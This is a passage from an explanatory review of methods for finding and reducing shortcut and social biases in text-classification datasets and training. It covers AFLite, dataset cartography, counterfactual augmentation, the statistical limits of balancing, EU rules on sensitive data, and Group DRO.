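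A stricter AFLite filter kept only 92,000 examples and was also applied to the evaluation data. RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI then fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. Much of the drop came from the harder test rather than a worse model. But human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, which suggests that AFLite had removed examples that were easy for legitimate reasons. A plain contradiction can be predictable because its meaning is clear, and AFLite cannot distinguish such an example from one that is predictable because of a shortcut.

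### Selecting by behaviour during training

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, sort examples by how a model's opinion of them changes during training. After each epoch, they record the probability that the model gives to the labelled answer. The mean of these probabilities is the example's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability. Three invented examples illustrate the regions that result:

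| Probability of the labelled answer over five epochs | Confidence | Variability | Region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | Easy to learn |
| 0.20, 0.90, 0.40, 0.80, 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.28 | Ambiguous |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.08, 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.02 | Hard to learn |

Most examples in the datasets studied were easy. Training only on the most ambiguous third improved accuracy on out-of-distribution tests from 61.8% to 63.5% for SNLI and from 65.0% to 66.9% for MNLI, with almost no loss on ordinary test data. On WinoGrande, where the model must decide which of two nouns fills a blank, a model trained on the ambiguous third scored 87.6% on an independent test, compared with 86.0% for one trained on the full dataset and 85.6% for one trained on a random third. Its accuracy on ordinary test data was one point lower than with the full dataset.

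Selecting too aggressively can make training fail. RoBERTa trained on less than a quarter of WinoGrande, all of it highly ambiguous examples, did no better than always giving the most common answer. Replacing a few of the ambiguous examples with easy ones fixed this, which suggests that a model needs some easy examples to start learning, but it also lowered out-of-distribution accuracy somewhat.

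Swayamdipta and colleagues found that many examples in the hard region were mislabelled, so deleting the region would remove many labelling errors. It could also remove correctly labelled bias-conflicting examples, which can end up there because the shortcut leads the model away from the right label throughout training. These examples can teach a classifier not to use the shortcut, so someone has to read the examples in the hard region before discarding them.

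### Removing the examples that harm the worst group

The method of Jain and colleagues, called Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M), aims directly at worst-group accuracy. It starts from an estimate of how much each training example raises or lowers the model's score for the correct answer on each validation example. Averaging these effects within each validation group shows which groups a training example helps and which it harms. D3M then combines the averages, giving more weight to groups on which the model does badly:

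score of a training example = Σ (weight of group × average effect on group)

weight of group = exp(loss on group) / Σ exp(loss on each group)

Suppose the loss is 0.2 on one group and 1.5 on another, so the groups get weights of 0.21 and 0.79. A training example that raises the first group's average score by 0.03 and lowers the second's by 0.02 has a weighted total of about −0.009. D3M removes the example because this total is negative, even though the example helps the first group more than it harms the second.

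On MNLI, this raised worst-group accuracy from 67.2% to 76.0%, far more than balancing did. The savings in data were clearest on a task of judging age from photographs, where the majority groups had 40,000 examples and the minority groups had 10,000. Balancing would have removed 30,000 examples, while D3M achieved a similar result by removing about 10,000.

D3M needs group labels for the validation data but not for the training data, and estimating the effects takes a lot of computation. Jain and colleagues averaged the estimates over 100 trained models. Their version that infers the groups from the estimated effects reached 75.0% on MNLI. For that dataset, however, they inspected the candidate groupings and picked the one that separated examples with and without negation, so the result still relied on knowing the shortcut.

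Many of the photographs that D3M flagged had wrong labels, such as platinum blond hair labeled as grey. Some of D3M's benefit may therefore come from removing label errors that occur mostly in one group.

### Deleting group terms

Scrubbing keeps every example but deletes the words that identify a group. When De-Arteaga and colleagues scrubbed names and pronouns from Bias in Bios, the gender gaps in true positive rates narrowed and overall accuracy stayed about the same, so scrubbing is a reasonable first step. The gaps were still correlated with the gender balance of each occupation, but less strongly, at 0.71 to 0.74 for the three classifiers instead of more than 0.8.

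The words left after scrubbing act as proxies for gender. A classifier trained to guess gender from scrubbed biographies relied most on "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". De-Arteaga and colleagues also examined the attention weights of their occupation classifier, which indicate how much it relies on each word. After scrubbing removed the pronouns, the weight on "women" rose for every occupation.

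Deleting a longer list of words helps only up to a point. Baksi and colleagues narrowed the gaps this way, but De-Arteaga and colleagues found too many words correlated with gender to delete them all. Some of these words, such as "women" in a gynaecologist's biography, may be relevant to the job.

Scrubbing has to cover both the training data and the texts the classifier later receives. In one test on biographies that still contained "she", a classifier trained on scrubbed biographies gave the word more attention than one trained with pronouns did. Its word embeddings linked "she" to words like "woman", so it could use the pronoun even though its training data didn't contain it.

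### Rewriting examples

Counterfactual data augmentation swaps group terms instead of deleting them. "The engineer said she would review the code" becomes "The engineer said he would review the code", and the label stays the same. The two-sided version keeps both sentences, so every other word in them appears equally often with each gender. The one-sided version keeps only the swapped sentence, which avoids doubling the dataset but can reverse the original imbalance.

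These swaps do make classifiers more consistent. Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Explainable Debiasing for Improving Fairness in Pre-trained Language Models*, swapped the gender terms in test sentences and counted how often BERT's prediction changed. In one classification task, 2.45 predictions changed for every 100 that didn't. Counterfactual augmentation lowered this to 0.84, and accuracy rose slightly. But a test that makes the same swaps as the training data can't detect proxies, because they stay the same in both versions of the sentence.

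Li, Du and colleagues find proxies by looking for words whose influence on the prediction differs between the female and male versions of a sentence. They add a loss term that penalises different predictions for the two versions and gives more weight to sentences containing such words, so their method works partly during training.

In a second kind of rewriting, an annotator makes the smallest edit that changes a text's label, such as turning a positive review into a negative one or an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction. Everything outside the edit appears once with each label, so the pair trains the classifier to rely only on the edited words.

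That lesson can be too narrow. Suppose an annotator makes the review "The plot is gripping and the camera work inventive" negative by changing it to "The plot is dull, despite the inventive camera work". The pair implies that "gripping" and "dull" matter and that "inventive" carries no information, although praise for the camera work is real evidence of a positive review. If most annotators edit the same few kinds of words, a classifier may learn to rely on those and neglect the rest.

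Joshi and He made this argument formally in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2022). They showed that such edits can prevent a model from learning useful features that annotators did not edit, and can even strengthen existing shortcuts. In inference data, for example, annotators who add "not" to turn entailed hypotheses into contradictions would strengthen the negation shortcut. Joshi and He propose making the edits more varied, not just adding more of the same kind.

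### Perturbing and refining in rounds

Two methods from 2023 automate the rewriting and repeat it until the dataset improves. Guo, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Debias NLU Datasets via Training-free Perturbations*, start with a list of suspect features and measure how far each one departs from an even spread over the labels:

z = (share of the label among examples with the feature − 1/number of labels) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

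Here p is 1 divided by the number of labels, and n is the number of examples with the feature. Suppose a word appears in 900 inference examples, half of them labeled as contradictions. With three labels, an even spread would make a third of them contradictions, so z is 10.6. If the word appeared in only nine examples with a similar skew, z would be about 1, and the skew could easily be due to chance.

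Their method, called PDD, keeps editing examples until every z falls below a threshold. If a feature appears too often with a label, PDD masks the feature and some of the surrounding words, and a language model fills the gaps. For example, "He is sleeping" and "Nobody sleeps" might become "He is awake" and "He sleeps", which still contradict each other but no longer contain "nobody". If a feature appears too rarely with a label, PDD keeps the feature, rewrites other words and adds the result as a new example.

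BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 63.3% to 69.0%. In fact verification, where a classifier decides whether a text supports a claim, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 62.5% on a test designed so that shortcuts based on the claim alone fail. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, accuracy rose from 35.8% to 42.3%, still below the 50% expected from guessing, and ordinary accuracy fell by about two points.

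The rewritten text often no longer matches its label, so PDD generates several candidates and keeps the one that a BERT classifier most confidently assigns to the intended label. Without this step, accuracy on HANS fell to 57.0%, well below the accuracy with no debiasing. PDD therefore depends on a classifier trained on the original, biased data. It also relies on people to choose the suspect features, and correcting a feature's link to one label can disturb its link to another.

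Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *IBADR*, avoid the hand-made list. They train a weak model on about 2,000 examples, which is enough to pick up shortcuts but not much else. If the weak model is confident in the right label, the example probably contains a shortcut. Each round then has four steps:

1. Sort all the examples by the weak model's confidence and divide them into five equal groups, each with its own code.
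2. Train a text generator to write an example when given a code and a label.
3. Ask the generator for new examples with a low-bias code.
4. Drop those whose labels look doubtful, and add the rest to the dataset.

After five rounds, MNLI had grown from 393,000 examples to about a million. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 71.7% on HANS and by about a point on the ordinary test data. A variant that generated text without the bias codes reached only 63.1% on HANS, so most of the gain there came from steering the generator towards less biased examples, not from the extra data.

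IBADR's main failure was that it could introduce a new shortcut. When the generator always received the lowest-bias code, it wrote repetitive examples, many of which just inserted "not" to make one sentence deny the other. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing at random among the low-bias codes and retraining the weak model in each round. Without these two changes, accuracy on HANS was about four points lower. Other patterns could remain, since the weak model can flag only shortcuts it has learned.

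### A complete pipeline, tested on data and on models

In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) combined several of these operations in a four-component pipeline and checked each operation separately. They used 50 million tokens of news, web pages and Wikipedia, and addressed gender, age and religious bias.

The word lists began with GPT-4.1, which proposed more than 1,000 terms for each gender. Frequency checks and a human review reduced these to 142 pairs. The reviewer removed ambiguous words such as "manager", which GPT-4.1 had listed as male.

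**Measuring representation.** The pipeline counts the terms for each group and compares the shares with an even split:

imbalance = ½ × Σ |group's share of the terms − 1/number of groups|

The text contained 592,243 male terms and 235,461 female terms. Female terms therefore made up 28.4% of the total, giving an imbalance of 0.216 on a scale from 0 (equal counts) to 0.5 (only one gender appears).

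One pipeline uses two language models to filter stereotypes out of the training data. The first model flags possible stereotypes, and the second, which is larger, labels linguistic features such as how general the claim is. A formula turns these features into a score, and the pipeline deletes sentences that score above a threshold. The pipeline's decisions matched human judgements on 79.9% of 134 difficult sentences. On another sample of 150 sentences about age, all flagged by the first model, the best F1 score was only 60%. The pipeline removed 13,452 of about 510,000 sentences that mentioned gender.

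**Counterfactual augmentation.** Görge and colleagues compared simple one-sided swapping with a more careful version that skips sentences about history or politics, uses a language model to choose most replacement words, and checks the result for grammar and factual accuracy. One person then reviewed 100 cases from each method and judged whether the decision to swap or leave the sentence was correct.

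| Attribute and method | Sentences changed | Imbalance before | Imbalance after | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender, simple | 38% | 0.216 | 0.121 | 40% |
| Gender, careful | 16% | 0.216 | 0.080 | 77% |
| Age, simple | 34% | 0.355 | 0.054 | 23% |
| Age, careful | 2% | 0.355 | 0.334 | 78% |
| Religion, simple | 30% | 0.409 | 0.217 | 6% |
| Religion, careful | 6% | 0.409 | 0.378 | 46% |

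For gender, the careful version was better in every respect. For age and religion, developers have to choose between balanced data with many nonsensical sentences and mostly sound data that is still unbalanced. Writers use "he" and "she" whether or not gender is relevant, but they usually mention someone's age or religion only when the sentence is about it, so changing the word can make the sentence nonsensical, as when "mosque" replaces "church" in a report about Easter.

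Görge and colleagues then fine-tuned three models, with 0.6, 1 and 8 billion parameters, on the text debiased for gender. They also fine-tuned each model on a similar amount of the original text, which separates the effect of debiasing from that of fine-tuning. Many earlier studies compared a debiased model only with the pretrained one.

Comparing these results with fine-tuning on the original text changes the conclusion. On RedditBias, a test where zero means no measured bias, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored −4.75 before fine-tuning, −1.55 after fine-tuning on the carefully debiased text, and −1.16 after fine-tuning on the original text. Across four standard bias tests and three models, the carefully debiased text gave a less biased result than the original text in only four of twelve comparisons. The simple version also did so in four.

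In a more specific test, debiasing had a clear effect but did not always reduce bias. The models completed sentences such as "The nurse is a ...", and the researchers counted the gendered words. After fine-tuning on the original text, about 80% of the larger Llama model's gendered words for stereotypically male occupations were male. After fine-tuning on the carefully debiased text, the split was almost even. For stereotypically female occupations, however, the share of female words rose from 60% to 74%. One-sided swapping had replaced male terms with female ones throughout the text, so the model used more female words for both groups of occupations, even though it already used too many for the stereotypically female ones.

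None of these tests measured a classifier, and a classifier fine-tuned on debiased labelled examples might respond differently. But the completions show that equal counts in the data do not guarantee equal treatment by the model, especially when a small dataset has to counteract what the model learned in pretraining.

### Filtering pretraining text

Görge and colleagues recommend starting with the pretraining data where possible. This usually means deleting documents that a word list or a classifier marks as toxic or low quality. They cite experiments with 1.5-billion-parameter models in which filtering out toxic text made the models generate less of it but also made them worse at recognising it, which is a problem for anyone building a moderation tool.

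Filters can also remove the language of minority groups. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and others, 2021) examined C4, a large web corpus that its creators had cleaned with a list of banned words. This filter removed 42% of the documents that were probably in African American English, compared with about 6% of those in White-aligned English. It also disproportionately removed text about minorities, since some words on such lists are used both in pornography and as ordinary terms for sexual orientation.

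Replacing the word list with a language model might not solve this. Törnberg measured dialect bias in models' labels, so a toxicity filter built on such a model could remove a larger share of AAVE than of standard English. The gap could be far larger for a quality filter that favoured professional-sounding prose. Törnberg tested short texts, not corpus filters, so the effect in a real pretraining corpus may differ in size. A developer can measure it by comparing the share of text that a filter removes in each dialect.

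## Why a large text dataset cannot be fully debiased

Each of the methods above removes some bias, but none removes all skew from a dataset, partly because most common words are at least slightly more frequent under one label than another. In a larger dataset, even smaller differences can be distinguished from chance. Removing every such difference would also remove what a classifier needs to learn.

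### When no single word should predict the label

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, start from the idea that meaning depends on how words combine. "Amazing" mostly appears in positive film reviews, but a reviewer can also write "not amazing" or use the word sarcastically. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as a word, carries any information about the label on its own. With two labels, this means:

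P(label | word) = 0.5 for every word

People rarely produce data like this. Gardner and colleagues model the process as a collector who draws reviews from a perfectly balanced source but rejects some of them. Suppose the collector rejects a negative review that contains "amazing" with probability r, then draws again. Among the reviews with "amazing" that remain:

positive share = 1/(2 − r)

If the collector rejects one in ten, the share is 1/1.9, or 52.6%. Collecting more reviews the same way makes the estimate of 52.6% more precise but doesn't bring the share closer to 50%. Gardner and colleagues don't think people literally work like this, but the result resembles many biases researchers have found in real datasets.

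To test whether a word departs from an even split, they use the z statistic that Guo and colleagues later used to decide which examples to rewrite. It counts the standard errors between the observed share and an even one. With two labels and n examples containing the word, the smallest deviation that reaches a chosen z is:

smallest detectable deviation = z / (2√n)

| Examples with the word | Deviation at two standard errors | Deviation at five standard errors |
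| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 points | 25 points |
| 10,000 | 1 point | 2.5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 points | 0.25 points |

A threshold of two standard errors is too lenient for testing a whole vocabulary. SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, and more than a thousand of them would cross that threshold by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore used a threshold equivalent to about five standard errors. A word with a true share of 52.6% would typically cross it after about 9,000 appearances.

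A very large number of SNLI words crossed even this threshold, including "for" and "to", which were linked to neutral hypotheses, and "there" and "near", which were linked to entailment. A random 24% of the data had far fewer such words, although the same crowd workers had written it. So a larger dataset isn't necessarily more biased, but more of its bias is detectable. For the same reason, a short list of flagged words doesn't prove that a small dataset is unbiased. *CKBP v2* (2023) applied the test to a commonsense evaluation set and flagged only 83 of 3,852 words.

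A detectable skew matters only if classifiers learn it. To test whether they do, Gardner and colleagues gave trained models single-word inputs and compared the 50 words most strongly linked to each label with the 50 least linked. On SNLI, the strongly linked words raised the probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, an inference dataset about a hundred times smaller, the effect for entailment was 2.2 points. The two datasets were tested with different models, and one-word inputs are unnatural, so dataset size may not explain all of the difference.

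Editing the texts can cancel a skew or reverse it. Suppose 60% of the reviews containing a certain word are positive, and annotators edit a random selection of them without changing that word. If half the edits change the label, 50% of the edited reviews are positive. If every edit changes the label, 40% are positive, which reverses the skew. In that case, combining the edited reviews with their originals would balance the labels, but only for words the annotators left unchanged.

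Gardner and colleagues checked two edited datasets. In a set of yes-or-no questions, where roughly half the edits changed the answer, almost every word's association with an answer fell within the range expected by chance. In film reviews, where nearly every edit changed the label, the edited texts were about as skewed as the originals. Hiring more annotators also helps only partly, because it averages out their personal habits but not the habits they share, perhaps from reading the same instructions.

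### Balancing words leaves the pairs unbalanced

Even a dataset that passes this test for every word can contain shortcuts. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a training set of four very short reviews:

| Text | Label |
| --- | --- |
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

In these four reviews, each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A classifier could fit them by learning that "not" reverses the meaning of the next word, but it could also memorise the four word pairs. If it memorised the pairs, it would call "not very good" positive because that phrase contains "very good". It would also have to guess the label of the one-word review "good", which contains none of the pairs.

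Balancing the pairs as well would remove this shortcut, but it can also remove the information needed for the task. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this with XOR ("exclusive or"), a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

| First input | Second input | Correct answer | Answer in the example added for balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
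| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two inputs can together determine an answer even when neither predicts it alone. Balancing the pairs requires adding each one again with the opposite answer, and then no classifier can do better than guessing. In a set of reviews, this would mean adding "very good" with a negative label. A whole document is also a combination of words, so balancing every combination up to the length of the longest document leaves a classifier nothing to learn.

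Balancing single words leaves some shortcuts in place, and balancing every combination of words removes too much of the information needed to learn the task. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some level in between would remove every shortcut and still keep enough of that information. Finding such a level would be hard in practice. The 28,000 words in SNLI can form about 392 million pairs, but the dataset has only 550,000 examples, so most pairs appear rarely or never. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some shortcuts and often helps classifiers on new data.

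Schwartz and Stanovsky also describe an arms race between filtering methods and models, in which larger models find subtler shortcuts and researchers then filter more aggressively. They take rising test scores as a sign of this. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a commonsense test built with adversarial filtering, rose from 47% for the first models to 93% for later ones, and accuracy on WinoGrande rose from 79% to 90%. But the scores would also have risen if the models had become better at the task, so they are weak evidence on their own.

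### A correlated word is not always a shortcut

The definition used by Gardner and colleagues treats every correlation between a word and a label as spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that a word can predict the label for very different reasons. Suppose a set of restaurant reviews has these proportions:

| Subject | Positive | Negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pizza | 40% | 10% |
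| Sushi | 10% | 40% |

The word "pizza" predicts a positive label 80% of the time, and "delicious" might too. But changing "pizza" to "sushi" in "The pizza was delicious" leaves the review positive, while changing "delicious" to "greasy" makes it negative. Eisenstein calls a label counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing the feature never changes the label. Correlations with such features are the most likely to fail elsewhere, because other reviewers may prefer sushi but are unlikely to use "delicious" as a complaint.

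Ordinary language rarely meets the standard of a competency problem, as negation illustrates. Suppose writers use negation in 10% of positive sentences ("wasn't disappointing") and 10% of negative ones ("wasn't delicious"). Positive adjectives then appear in 90% of the positive sentences and 10% of the negative ones, although nobody has introduced any bias. Writers would have to use negation in half of the sentences of each kind for neither the adjective nor the negation to predict the sentiment. Eisenstein points out that a richer grammar adds more such conditions, so data that meet all of them should be extremely rare.

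Words would still matter in a dataset that met the standard. If half the sentences of each kind were negated, as in the four short reviews, "delicious" would no longer predict the label by itself, but replacing it with "greasy" would still reverse the meaning.

Eisenstein's criterion misses negation, the best-known shortcut in natural language inference. Adding "not" to a hypothesis often changes whether it contradicts the premise, so the label is not invariant to "not". Eisenstein concludes that separating harmful correlations from harmless ones takes knowledge of the task, such as knowing that the sentiment of a film review shouldn't depend on who the actors are.

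The dispute about words like "amazing" is partly about goals. Gardner and colleagues agree that a developer who only wants to classify film reviews accurately should let the model use the word. They want to exclude it when the aim is to build or test a system that understands language. Schwartz and Stanovsky go further and argue that a good reader needs default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift, because most texts leave much of their context unstated. Balancing a dataset to remove these assumptions would deprive a model of useful knowledge.

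Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather train models on more examples of negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and let a classifier decline to answer when a text is unclear. They tested a fine-tuned RoBERTa model on a sentence in which a reviewer says that, to their "great surprise", a film was not what they had expected. The surprise could have been pleasant or unpleasant, but the model classified the sentence as positive with 99.99% confidence. This single example doesn't show how common such overconfidence is. Schwartz and Stanovsky also suggest replacing large training sets with a few examples in a prompt, but prompted models also have label bias and stereotypes.

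Social bias is their main exception. A link between gender and surgery may be real in the data, and using it could raise a classifier's average accuracy, but there are good reasons to prevent that. Balancing is then worth attempting, although the statistical limits still apply.

### Finding the shortcuts

Developers can correct only the biases they know about. Word lists and statistical tests catch individual words, but a model can also use tone, length or topic as a shortcut. Automatic discovery, as in the work of Ravuru and Srivastava, can find more biases, but the results still depend on which features the search includes.

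Real biases are also harder to find than those in many benchmarks. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, measure a bias in two ways. Its magnitude is how far the labels of examples with a feature depart from the labels overall:

magnitude = Σ P(label) × log[P(label) / P(label | feature)]

The prevalence of bias in a dataset is the share of examples that contain any feature whose magnitude exceeds a chosen threshold. In the artificial benchmarks examined, every example contained such a feature. At a low threshold of 0.1, the prevalence was only 8% in COCO, a collection of photographs, and 15% in COMPAS. Methods that infer an unknown bias from a deliberately biased model did poorly when few examples carried the bias.

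In Civil Comments, about 28% of comments that mention Black identity are labelled toxic, compared with 11% overall. With natural logarithms, the magnitude is 0.086, so a search with a threshold of 0.1 would miss a group whose rate of toxic labels is two and a half times the average. A lower threshold would find the group, but also many harmless features of similar strength.

Scores that rank training examples don't fully solve this problem. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) found that widely used scores for choosing informative examples depend largely on the shortcuts. They instead scored the shortcut and the task-relevant content separately. Standard training on the examples this method selected, sometimes only 10% of the data, outperformed leading debiasing methods.

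Not knowing the groups lowers accuracy more on some datasets than on others. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) compares methods by their worst-group accuracy over ten training runs. On MNLI, standard training reached 68.1%, the better of two methods without group labels reached 73.4%, and a method with group labels reached 77.7%. On Civil Comments, the figures were 57.1%, 69.3% and 69.9%, so the labels added only 0.6 points. Even with labels, the classifier was wrong on about three in ten comments in its worst group.

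### Groups that are too small or wrongly labelled

Balancing one attribute at a time can miss a bias against a combination of attributes. The table shows an invented dataset with the same number of comments in each cell.

| Share of comments that are toxic | Standard English | AAVE | Both dialects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Women | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Both genders | 10% | 10% | 10% |

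Neither gender nor dialect predicts toxicity by itself, but men who write in AAVE have three times as many toxic comments as women who do. The developer therefore has to look at combinations of attributes, and the groups quickly become too small to use as more attributes are combined. The eight identities marked in Civil Comments can appear in 256 combinations, or 512 groups once each is split into toxic and non-toxic comments. Suppose three identities each appear independently in 4% of the 448,000 comments. About 717 comments would mention any given two of them, and about 29 would mention all three. If 11% of those 29 were toxic, there would be about three toxic comments to learn from.

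Such groups are also too small for a reliable measure of a classifier's accuracy. If a classifier labels 56% of 29 comments correctly, the standard error is about nine percentage points. To match a group of three comments, undersampling would have to cut every other group to three, and oversampling would have to repeat the same three comments thousands of times.

Ravuru and Srivastava keep the number of groups manageable by balancing each shortcut separately and then pooling the results. For nine shortcuts and three labels, this takes 54 groups, while crossing all of them would take 1,536. However, combinations of shortcuts can remain skewed.

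Group labels can also be wrong, especially when a program assigns them. Suppose 4% of comments mention an identity, and a program flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It flags 8.4% of all comments, but only 43% of the flagged comments mention the identity. If the true toxicity rates are 28% for the group and about 10% for everyone else, the rate among flagged comments is only 18%. The developer would see a gap of 8 points instead of 18, and balancing the flagged comments would leave much of the real gap in place.

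The labels that classifiers learn to predict are uncertain too. Suppose ten annotators review 100 comments, and 20 comments get at least seven votes for "toxic" while another 10 get exactly six. A majority vote would label 30% of the comments toxic, but a rule requiring seven votes would label 20% toxic. A dataset balanced under one rule may be skewed under the other. Statistical analysis can't settle which rule is right, because the annotators disagree about what counts as toxic.

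All these problems grow with the size of the data. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 33,000 years to read a corpus of a trillion words. Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge that editing pretraining data is very difficult at this scale. Developers therefore rely on automatic filters and check samples by hand, but the filters can themselves be biased, for example against dialects.

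### What EU law allows developers to record

Checking for bias against an ethnic or religious group usually requires data about who belongs to it, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such data. *Article 4a*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated copy of the current rule, lists the special categories as race and ethnicity, political views, religious and philosophical convictions, trade union membership, genetics, health, biometric data used to identify people, and sex life or sexual orientation. Gender and age are not on the list, so a developer who measures gender gaps in biographies doesn't need the exception in Article 4a, although the ordinary data protection rules still apply.

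Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or put them on the market, to look for harmful or discriminatory bias in their datasets and correct it. High-risk systems include tools that screen job applicants. As first adopted, Article 10(5) let these providers use special categories of data for this purpose in exceptional cases. Legal commentary from before July 2026, such as *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025), discusses the exception under that number.

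The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted Article 10(5) and put a broader Article 4a in its place. It has been in force since July 27, 2026. The data must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and the developer has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
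- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The developer deletes the data after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first.
- The developer's records explain why the sensitive data were strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

The main change is that the exception now also covers deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. A platform could therefore use it to check a toxicity classifier even if the classifier isn't high-risk. The bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article gives particular weight to systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, which is how feedback loops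 in training data arise. The exception does not oblige these additional users to look for bias.

The timing also changed. Article 4a applies now so that providers can prepare before the obligations in Article 10 begin, on December 2, 2027 for systems such as hiring tools and on August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Pingen reports in *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* that the extension was a central concern for the EU's data protection authorities in January 2026, before it became law.

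The exception makes group labels lawful in more cases, but they are still hard to get and keep. Few datasets record the religion or ethnicity of the people in them, and guessing these from names or dialect produces the labelling errors described above. Deleting the data after a correction also makes it harder to check whether the bias returns when the developer retrains the classifier, and the ban on access by other parties could make outside audits harder.

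The underlying data protection rules may also change. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that on October 21, EU member states agreed on their position on a separate proposal, the data omnibus, which would make more personal data available for AI training.

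## Training methods that use known groups or known shortcuts

Training-time debiasing leaves the dataset unchanged and alters how much a classifier gains from using a shortcut. The developer still has to know what to correct. Each method needs that knowledge in a different form, such as a group label for every training example, a model of the shortcut, a small balanced dataset, or data from sources in which the shortcut varies in strength.

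### Raising the weight of the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided MNLI into six groups by label and negation. The smallest, entailed hypotheses with a negation word, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, or 0.7%. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) ignores the size of the groups and minimises the loss of whichever one is doing worst:

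Group DRO loss = largest of the groups' average losses

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, and the weights add up to 1. Each step updates the weights first and the classifier second:

new weight of group ∝ old weight × exp(step size × loss on group)

change in parameters = −learning rate × Σ (weight of group × gradient of the group's loss)

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.5. With a step size of 0.5, the update multiplies the weights by 1.11 and 2.12, which gives 0.34 and 0.66 after rescaling. If the losses stayed the same, the next update would give 0.21 and 0.79. In practice, the extra weight helps the classifier improve on the second group, and the weights move back once that group's loss falls below the other's. An earlier algorithm picked only the group with the highest loss at each step, which sometimes made training unstable.

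Group DRO fails if the classifier can fit all its training data. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, once until it fit almost every example and once for a small fixed number of epochs (early stopping).

| Training | Worst group, training data | Worst group, test data | Average, test data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, full | 99.9% | 65.7% | 82.5% |
| Group DRO, full | 99.0% | 66.4% | 82.0% |
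| Standard, early stopping | 78.6% | 66.0% | 82.8% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 83.3% | 77.7% | 81.4% |

Like fixed weights, the group weights in Group DRO hardly matter once the loss is close to zero everywhere. By then the classifier has memorised the small groups instead of learning a rule for them, so its accuracy on new data from those groups is low. Early stopping keeps the losses above zero, so the classifier has to trade off performance between groups. Early stopping did not improve accuracy on the worst group under standard training, so the gain comes from combining it with Group DRO. A much stronger penalty on large model weights also worked for images, but it did not help BERT.

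Fixed weights based on group size did not achieve the same result. Accuracy on the worst MNLI group was 64.8%, below the 66.4% of standard training in the same comparison, because the classifier fitted the rarest group extremely well at the expense of the others. Sagawa and colleagues prove that for simple (convex) models, some set of fixed weights always leads to the Group DRO solution. Such weights may not exist for neural networks, and finding the right ones would be as hard as running Group DRO.

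Models also memorise small groups more easily, so their training loss on these groups is lower than their loss on new data from the same groups. One refinement adds C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the size of the group and C is a constant the developer tunes. On bird photographs, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but not for the texts the classifier later receives. If a group has noisy labels, its loss stays high whatever the classifier learns, so Group DRO can keep raising that group's weight to little benefit.

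### Robust optimisation applied to the language model

Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, applied the same idea to language models instead of classifiers. They trained BERT and three related models to predict hidden words in 157,076 template sentences about gender, race or religion. Their method, RobustDebias, uses a small extra network to sort the sentences into groups by their representations, with more weight on the rarer of the three categories. The language model then trains on the largest losses within each group.

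On StereoSet, a test in which 50% means no preference for stereotyped text, BERT scored 59.2% after standard training on these sentences, 59.8% after Group DRO and 52.3% after RobustDebias. Group DRO helped more with RoBERTa, which scored 65.1%, 58.6% and 54.9% with the same three methods. All three methods used the same sentences, so the differences come from the training objective rather than the extra training text.

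It is less clear why RobustDebias works. A high loss means that a hidden word is hard to predict, which does not necessarily mean that the model has learned a stereotype about the group. The method needs no word lists, but it needs a category label for each sentence. Gandhi and colleagues did not train a classifier on the debiased models, so the benefit might not survive fine-tuning.

### Training alongside a model of the shortcut

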